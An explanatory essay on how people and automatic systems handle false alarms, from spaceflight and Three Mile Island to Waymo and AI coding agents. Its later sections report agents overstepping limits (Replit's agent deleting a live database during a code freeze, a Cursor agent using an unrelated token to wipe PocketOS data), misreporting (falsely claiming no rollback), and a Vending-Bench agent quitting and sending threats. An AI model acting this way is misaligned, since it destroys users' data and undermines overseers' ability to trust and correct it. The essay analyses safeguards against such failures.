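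Ejecting would have subjected both men to more than 20 times the force of gravity, and Stafford thought he would have had back pain for months at best. If a needless ejection was a twentieth as bad as staying on a rocket that had left the pad, ejecting was the better choice when the chance of liftoff was above about 5%. If the clock alone made the chance of liftoff 50%, and an astronaut would fail to feel a real liftoff once in 1,000 times, feeling nothing reduced the chance to about 0.1%.

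Schirra stayed, and the crew flew three days later. But engineers found from the engine data that thrust had begun to fall before the plug dropped out. Months earlier, technicians had left a plastic dust cover inside one engine, and it would have stopped the launch anyway. According to AmericaSpace's *Of Minds & Men* (2013), Schirra later wrote that he would probably have ejected if he had known about this second fault. More information might therefore have made him eject from a rocket that did not explode.

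### Failed sensors on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger took off on 29 July 1985 with three main engines. Two sensors on each engine measured the temperature at a fuel pump, because an overheated pump could make the engine explode. Each engine's computer shut the engine down if the readings passed a limit called the redline, but ignored readings so high that only a broken sensor could explain them.

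According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one sensor on engine 1 failed 221 seconds after liftoff, and the other crossed the redline at 343 seconds. The second sensor's reading had been drifting upwards but was not high enough for the computer to reject it, so the computer shut down the engine. Engineers later concluded that the pump had been healthy. An overheating pump would have changed the position of a valve and the pressure in the engine, but both had stayed normal, according to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985).

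After the first shutdown, the Shuttle automatically blocked temperature shutdowns on the other two engines. About seven minutes into the flight, Challenger was going fast enough to reach a landing site in Europe on one engine. Jenny Howard, the controller in Houston who monitored the engines, then had the crew turn the temperature shutdowns back on, because they could now survive another needless one.

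Just after eight minutes, Challenger passed the last point at which it could land in Europe and dispose of its fuel tank safely. It now needed two engines to reach orbit. Five seconds later, a sensor on engine 3 failed, and the engine's other sensor gave a reading close to the redline. Howard called for the crew to switch the protection off again. The two engines ran for another minute and a half and put Challenger into a lower but usable orbit.

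Howard had evidence that the engine's computer did not use. She knew that three of the six sensors had failed, which made a bad sensor a likely explanation for another high reading, and the other readings from the engines looked good. She also knew that Challenger could no longer lose an engine safely. Either a needless shutdown or an engine explosion could now have killed the crew, so the engine should have shut down only if its pump was more likely than not to be overheating.

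Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, cautioned that nobody could be sure engine 3 would have shut down without Howard's call. According to the mission report, the engine's remaining sensor stayed within its limits, which gives his caution some support. Howard's decision was still sound, because she could not have known the sensor would stay within them.

### Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had much longer to think. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

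Emergency pumps started automatically and sent 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level was high in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. They had been trained to keep that tank from filling completely. But the level was high because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank, while the reactor core was losing the water that covered it. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps running at full flow.

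The operators had evidence that water was escaping, because the pressure was falling while the level rose. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the control room gave them no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and jammed at one point.

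Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in September 1977. It didn't cause a serious accident because the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other plants what operators should do. The Kemeny Commission accepted that leaving the cooling on would have prevented a serious accident, but it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

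### A healthy rocket and a flyable jet

Range safety officers can end a rocket's flight to keep it from falling on people. On 25 May 2017, their equipment lost contact with the first Electron rocket four minutes after it took off from New Zealand, when it was 224 kilometres up. The officers followed their procedure for lost data and terminated the flight.

Rocket Lab, which built the rocket, traced the data loss to a contractor who had not switched on error correction in a receiving device. In a statement published by SpaceNews, the company said engineers recovered the data by replaying the recorded radio signals through a correctly configured device. The US Army, which supplied the safety team, agrees that the rocket was on a safe path (Roberts, 2018, *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*).

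The procedure was reasonable, because an officer who cannot track a rocket won't know if it turns towards a town. But Rocket Lab's own equipment had no similar loss of data. Neither account reports that the officers could see its readings, or that the procedure would have let them use those readings. The officers' decision was therefore close to an automatic response.

Many rockets now carry software that decides on board whether to end the flight, so a fault in ground equipment is less likely to cause a needless termination. NASA reports that 18 companies have requested a version it developed for use at any US launch range, and that Rocket Lab was among the first.

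Colonel Charles Del Pizzo, a US Marine Corps F-35B pilot, had more freedom to decide. On 17 September 2023, he was flying in heavy rain near Charleston, South Carolina, when an electrical fault disabled both main radios and several navigation aids. The War Zone's *Sacked Marine Pilot Whose F-35B Flew Without Him After Ejecting* quotes official findings that his helmet display and main cockpit screen also failed at least three times. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, he decided that the aircraft was out of control and ejected. The aircraft flew on for 64 nautical miles, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marine pilot loses command after ejecting from F-35B that kept flying* (2024).

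The investigators blamed pilot error because the pilot had ejected from a flyable aircraft. They also acknowledged the storm and the electrical and display failures, according to II MEF's *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II*, a Marine Corps release. They found that the aircraft's standby instruments were still accurate when he ejected. His decision may still have been reasonable given what he could make out at the time. A pilot who waits for better evidence will probably die if the jet really is out of control near the ground.

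### What separated the good decisions from the bad ones

The time available does not explain why some people judged correctly and others did not. Schirra had seconds and decided correctly, while the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still got it wrong. The people who failed also had a second source of evidence: a pressure gauge at Three Mile Island, another set of receivers for Electron, and standby instruments in the F-35B.

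Schirra and Howard had contrary evidence that they could take in immediately, and they were free to act on it. Howard's team had also rehearsed a very similar failure of the same engine three days before the launch. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned a rule about water level that was wrong for the accident they faced, and their emergency procedure did not include a way to recognise that accident.

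The evidence also has to be reliable for the question at hand. Schirra was right to trust his body over his instruments, because a person lying on a rocket can feel whether it has started to move. A pilot disoriented in cloud has to rely on his instruments, because the inner ear confuses turning, tilting and acceleration, and he can't reliably feel which way up he is.

Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and hindsight makes the right evidence look more obvious than it was. Still, they suggest that instead of asking whether people or machines judge alarms better, designers could more usefully ask whether a given person in a given emergency will have good evidence that the automatic system lacks.

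### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A person with good evidence may still be too busy to use it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars that waited too long for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

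The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began updating the software to give cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, Waymo decided that its cars needed less human checking. To judge that decision, an outsider would need to know how often employees had corrected a car's reading of a dark signal, but Waymo's account does not include that figure.

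In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspected that Waymo might also have managed its queue badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He also said the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, but Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation. Smith has argued for several years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that a car cannot meet it by stopping in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

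Other critics want regulators to act. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman argued that companies should have to prove their cars can cope with an earthquake. Cyprus Mail reports that both want extra permit requirements for large fleets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which issue robotaxi permits, said they were looking into the blackout. The department was also drafting standards for remote drivers.

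Blasting News (2026), a less established outlet, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines. Waymo had 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, so each assistant would cover about 36 if all 70 were on duty. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department complained that police and firefighters were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo said it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but gave no numbers.

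### How a queue stops a fleet

Remote staff can quickly fall behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 300 cars on the road and 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary night, each car drives for an hour between requests, so only two or three cars are waiting at any moment.

In a blackout, each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, then stops and requests help. The assistants still release only 40 cars a minute, so at any time 80 cars are moving and 220 are stopped, each for an average of five and a half minutes.

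| Blackout response | Assistants | Minutes of driving between requests | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 2 | 220 |
| Twice the staff | 40 | 2 | 140 |
| Half the requests | 20 | 4 | 140 |
| Four times the staff | 80 | 2 | 60 |
| A quarter of the requests | 20 | 8 | About 20 |

Doubling the staff helps as much as halving the requests. Beyond that, cutting requests works better, because even with plenty of staff, each car stops for 30 seconds every time it asks. This supports Waymo's software change, provided the cars skip a request only when they are very likely to be right. It also helps explain why the company could manage smaller outages. As long as requests arrive more slowly than staff can answer them, hardly any cars wait, so a company can get close to its limit without noticing.

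### When people stop responding

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore true ones even when they have time to respond. In an experiment published in *Ergonomics* in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had volunteers respond to alarms while doing another task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

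Matching, or responding only as often as alarms are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. In the reactor example from the first section, 9% of alarms are true. An operator who shuts down for every alarm loses about 0.9 units per alarm on average, while one who shuts down for a random 9% of them misses most of the real hazards and loses about 82 units per alarm.

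In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies and found that people tended to do worse with an automatic aid than without it when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment that year, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms damaged people's use of an aid more broadly than missed alarms did. False alarms made people respond less well to the aid's alarms and trust it less when it was silent.

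Professionals may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, who have little at stake. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied about 500 automatic warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alarms were no more likely to ignore true ones. The controllers could check each warning against their radar screens, which may be why false alarms did less harm there than in the laboratory. If so, giving people better evidence may help prevent alarm fatigue as well as individual mistakes.

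### Designing an override

A good override therefore depends on what the person can see. The display should show the alarm next to at least one measurement that does not depend on the same sensor, along with what the equipment has actually done. At Three Mile Island, a light connected to the valve itself would have shown the operators that it was open. A range safety officer could see a second receiver's data on the same screen. Remote assistants have a harder problem because they rely on the car's own cameras. Blasting News reports that US accident investigators found that one of Waymo's assistants told a car to pass a school bus while the bus's warning lights were flashing.

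An override should also block as little as possible. Howard's call blocked automatic shutdown on both remaining engines, although only one had the new sensor failure. If the healthy engine had then developed a real fault, its computer could not have shut it down. A switch that ignored only the suspect temperature readings would have left more protection in place. But a controller with seconds to act also needs a simple command, so designers should prepare narrow overrides for the failures they consider most likely.

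The override should end when the reason for it ends. In her first change, for example, Howard restored the protection as soon as the crew could survive another shutdown. At Three Mile Island, a timer could have returned the emergency pumps to full flow after ten minutes unless the operators checked the pressure and chose to reduce the flow again, which might have limited the damage. A fixed timer would have suited Challenger less well, because it might have restored the protection when a false reading could do the most harm. In such cases, the override should end when the vehicle enters a new phase.

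Every override needs a record of what the person saw, what they did and whether the alarm proved true. These records would show how often people are wrong, which a designer needs to know before letting them decide. They can also help prevent accidents elsewhere if someone passes on the lesson, which nobody did after Davis-Besse.

Designers must also decide what each machine does when nobody answers a particular kind of question, and tell the operators. Waymo's cars could wait for 20 seconds at a dark signal and then cross it as a four-way stop, so operators would have 20 seconds to stop the car instead of having to approve the crossing. That default would be reasonable at a quiet junction but bad where a police officer is directing traffic, so a car that detects an officer should keep waiting or find another route.

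Finally, a company has to plan its staffing for alarms that arrive together. In the illustrative fleet, an ordinary night keeps two or three assistants busy, but a blackout would need at least 60. Few companies would pay to keep that many on shift. They can keep extra people on call, borrow staff from cities that still have power, and respond first to cars that are blocking others. They can also let one person answer for many cars, for example by confirming that every signal in a district is dark. This would clear the queue quickly, but a single mistake would send hundreds of cars through junctions where other drivers had a green light. An answer that covers a whole district should therefore need a second person's agreement and expire within minutes unless someone renews it.

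## When a software agent raises the alarm itself

In the machines described so far, one part raises the alarm and another selects the response. Engineers can test a touchdown sensor separately from the code that cuts the engines. An agent that uses a language model to generate text and run commands often has no such division. The same model reads an odd result, generates an explanation, chooses a response and carries it out, so the agent can act on a wrong explanation without any separate check.

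False alarms are also harder to count in such agents. A sensor has a defined signal, so its makers can record how often it is wrong, but an agent can treat almost anything as a sign of trouble, including an empty search result, a late parcel or a rejected password.

### A late delivery in Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It emailed suppliers, set prices and instructed a second agent that did the physical work, such as stocking the machine. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. However, the model sold nothing in at least one run.

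In its shortest run, the agent ordered goods and received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it told the second agent to stock the machine, but the goods had not arrived yet, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent treated the error as a system failure. It also acted as though ten days without sales would end the run, when the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business had closed.

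The business had not closed, so the daily fee continued. The agent addressed a report to the FBI describing the fee as theft. When it received automatic messages with instructions to continue, it replied that the business was dead, and it eventually sent blank replies, although it still had $476 of its $500.

Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery confirmation email or checking the stock again later. The continuing fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent treated it as a reason to raise a second alarm. A language model's input for each reply includes the recent conversation, so the closure notice was probably an old error that was never cleared, like Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown signal.

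Other models made the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the goods arrived, and then sent its supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it compared the date of the delivery email with the date of its failed attempt to stock the machine. The timing of these failures was only weakly correlated (0.17) with when each model's memory filled up, so running out of memory does not explain them.

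These models date from early 2025, and newer ones can run the business for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A missing parcel is now sometimes a real problem, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every such alarm. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a version where several agents compete. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, but that figure is for an agent without competitors.

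Newer models evidently make fewer errors or recover from more of them, but the scores do not show which. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, warns that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Empty queries at Replit

The vending agent could harm only a simulation, but in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app and had ordered the freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

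The agent had apparently received empty results from database queries. An empty result can mean that data has disappeared, that the query contains a typo, or that the program is connected to the wrong database. The test and live versions of Lemkin's app shared a database, although he had assumed they used separate ones. A command the agent ran during development could therefore destroy live data.

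The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He tried Replit's rollback function and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack (2025) noted that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback reversed database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to it. This second false alarm could have done more lasting harm than the first, because someone who accepts that data is gone may stop looking for it.

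Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent found that a login credential didn't match the one the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's hosting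 provider.

The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command that deleted the volume holding PocketOS's live database. Within nine seconds, the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway listed with it. The latest other copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

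The credential mismatch may have been real, but the harm came from a wrong diagnosis and an unsuitable response, as it did when the Cruise taxi misread a real collision.

Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used the API, the interface programs use to send commands, where deletion was immediate. Crane complained that every token gave complete control. Abdelwahab countered that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses, could do far more than that task required.

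They also disagreed about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Abdelwahab replied that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway on this point. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, made contact with Crane that Sunday. Crane's post was reaching millions of people by then, so other customers could hardly count on the same treatment.

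ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token and an old API command that lacked the delay.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. The lack of a delay had already affected another customer. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee answers that deletion through the API is permanent.

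### What an agent's confession is worth

Newspapers widely quoted both agents' apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents the second apology as the agent's testimony "on the record, in writing".

A language model generates such a text, like any other, by continuing the conversation. The conversation already contains a destructive command and an angry question about it, so an apology is likely whatever caused the command. The ratio r, used earlier to measure what a second source adds, may therefore be close to 1. Replit's agent also made a false statement about the rollback in an equally certain tone.

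Investigators could test an agent's confession by giving the session record to a different model, telling it that it had run the commands, and asking why. If the second model gave much the same explanation, the original confession would carry no special information about the cause. Logs of the commands and of the data each agent received are better evidence. They can show that a query came back empty, for example, but not why the model responded by deleting something. The claim that empty queries set off the Replit deletion rests partly on the agent's own account, so it is less certain than the deletion itself.

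### The dispute over Kiro

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether an agent caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The outage affected a tool that shows customers their costs. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

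Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than intended, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", although the newspaper had quoted the company discussing "both instances" and saying that the second affected no customer-facing AWS service.

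The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can choose a bad action and a permission error can let it through. Nobody has published what the agent noticed before it acted, so the case is weak evidence about false alarms. Amazon's main remedy was to require a second person to review access to live systems. The Financial Times reports that the engineers had skipped this step, which they normally followed.

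*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a clearer case of a false alarm. A set-up mistake on a new laptop led Anthropic's Claude Code to treat engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website as a set of duplicates to clean up. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS. He said he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent plan and carry out every step.

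### Look before deleting

Suppose that in the PocketOS case, leaving the credential mismatch alone would have wasted one hour of work, and that deleting the wrong volume wasted 10,000 hours. Under the decision rule from the first section, the agent should have deleted the volume only if it was more than 99.99% likely to be right. Checking first would have done little harm, since a test system with a bad login can usually wait.

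The easiest safeguard is a read-only check, a query that changes nothing. One query might have shown which service was using the PocketOS volume. A check helps only if its result could show that the agent's explanation is wrong. Repeating a query on the wrong database would return the same empty result, and Haiku checked its stock only once, too early to help.

A dry run goes further by listing everything a command would change, without changing it. For Grigorev, it would have listed a network, several services and a database full of course records, which do not look like duplicates. For PocketOS, it might have listed only a volume's long identification code, which neither a person nor a model could have recognised as live data. The list should include each item's name, what is using it and when it last changed.

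### Make the mistake recoverable

Delayed deletion, or soft delete, works even when every check has failed. The data disappears from use but stays in storage for a set time, so the deletion can be undone if somebody notices in time. If people take 12 hours on average to notice a missing volume, and the chance of noticing is the same in every hour, about 2% of mistaken deletions will go unnoticed for more than 48 hours. If they take three days on average, about half will. PocketOS noticed at once because its service stopped, but with a 48-hour window, an archive deleted on Friday afternoon would be lost if nobody opened it until Monday.

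The delay can confuse and inconvenience users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user describes trying five times to delete a volume before learning that the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. In another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), the company's support bot explains that nobody can shorten the window. This is inconvenient for someone who wants data gone, but it also prevents an agent from forcing the deletion through when it appears to have failed. A clear message that deletion is pending would remedy the confusion.

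Delayed deletion of a volume does not protect a database that an agent empties or overwrites from inside. Recovering the data requires a backup made before the change and kept where the same command and credentials cannot reach it. Otherwise, one action can remove both the data and its backup, which is a common-cause failure. If 2% of mistaken deletions are not reversed before the delay ends and a separate backup fails one time in 20, about one mistaken deletion in 1,000 will be permanent, as long as the two failures are unrelated.

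Narrow credentials prevent the damage. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted live data, whatever the agent's diagnosis. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, so companies have to limit every token an agent can find. Narrow permissions also block some useful work, and people who tire of this tend to grant broader ones.

### Approval and fatigue

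Crane wants destructive commands to need a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as one sent to a person's phone. But people stop reading requests when they get too many, as they do with alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

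A test by Anthropic is better evidence. It put a dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of 1,053 testers, and 143 of them caught it, according to the software blog Hyrax. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate classifier that automatically checks each proposed action blocked 937 of the same commands.

The classifier's error rates vary greatly with the kind of test. Resilient Cyber quotes earlier figures from Anthropic, which makes the classifier and has an interest in its success. In those figures, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real "overeager" ones, in which an agent did more than its user had asked. An outside test used 128 scenarios with deliberately unclear instructions, such as requests to clean up files or restart services. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human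 Review?*, a second-hand summary from BestHub, reports that the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in that test and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Test | Unsafe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People | Dangerous command among routine prompts | 14% |
| Classifier | The same commands | 89% |
| Classifier | Real overeager actions | 83% |
| Classifier | Scenarios with unclear instructions | 19% |

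Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Replit's shared database and the overly broad permissions on PocketOS's token were both hidden facts of that kind. Anthropic also advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

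Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would keep the number of prompts low, but that is not enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also has to state the consequence in words a tired person will notice, such as "this deletes the live database and its backups." Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes and infers that they read plans carefully. Users may reject many plans over taste, but a person reviewing a plan at least sees the diagnosis along with the command.

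### Stopping to ask

An agent can also be allowed to give up. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on simulated tasks in which a mistaken action could do harm. Adding a few lines that explicitly told the models to quit when unsure raised their safety scores by 0.39 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness scores by only 0.03. However, language models also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the gain on real systems could be quite different.

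Quitting is a kind of shutdown, and it is safe only if somebody takes over. The vending agent quit on a false alarm, and its machine stood empty because nobody was there to read its messages. An agent should therefore leave the system as it found it, send its question to a named person, and separate what it observed from what it inferred. For example, it should report that the login failed, which the person can check, separately from its diagnosis that the volume is corrupt.

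Waiting for an answer is sometimes dangerous, for example when an intruder is copying data. The agent can then take a reversible step, such as suspending an account or disconnecting a server, and ask afterwards. Deleting the affected files is rarely the right first step, since it also destroys evidence.

### Can a model check its own alarm?

Supporters of self-checking can point to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corrected its own false alarm when it compared two dates. The study of quitting also suggests that models have some usable information about when they are likely to be wrong, because a simple instruction made them act on it. Self-checks are fast and take little compute, so an agent can run one before every risky command, even when no person is available.

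Sceptics reply that the same model, rereading the same conversation, will usually repeat its first interpretation. The vending agent had hundreds of messages in which to reconsider. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models often did worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their answers without new information. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result may no longer hold, but a self-check still fails the earlier test of whether two sources run different software.

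*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by a company founder, argues for a separate authorisation step between a model's proposal and its execution. This step would first check whether the evidence about the current situation is reliable enough for the action. A high probability from the model would not count as permission. The review is about robots and vehicles and does not test the proposal, but such a step would restore the separate decision logic that these software agents lack.

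Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two checks, one of whether an action is dangerous and one of whether the alarm behind it is true. Anthropic's classifier does the first, and it can often do so without information about whether the alarm is true. For example, deleting a live database because of a login error is a bad idea even if the error is real. The second check is harder, and how well it works depends on whether it uses new evidence or only re-examines the old.

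An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would build pairs of simulated incidents that look identical to the agent at first, with a real fault in one and a harmless cause in the other. An empty query, for example, would come from lost data in half the cases and from a wrong connection in the rest. Once the agent had raised an alarm, the researchers would assign the case at random to one of these checks:

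- The same model reviews its conclusion in the same conversation.
- The same model starts afresh, with the raw data but without the first explanation.
- A different model gets the same raw data.
- The same model must first run a read-only query that could prove it wrong.

For each check, researchers would count how often it confirmed true alarms and how often it confirmed false ones. Suppose the first check confirmed 95% of true alarms and 90% of false ones. An alarm with a 9% chance of being true would still have a chance of only about 9% after the check confirmed it. If a second check that started afresh still confirmed 95% of true alarms but only 20% of false ones, the chance would rise to about 32%. Detecting a smaller difference in the share of false alarms confirmed, such as 50% against 40%, would take about 390 false alarms for each check, a modest number for a simulation.

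If the fresh review did as well as the different model, companies could rely on one model and withhold its first explanation. If the read-only query were the only check that helped, rereading would be a waste of time and agents should have to gather new evidence. If every check still confirmed most of the false alarms, companies would have to rely on delayed deletion, separate backups and narrow credentials, which don't depend on the model being right.
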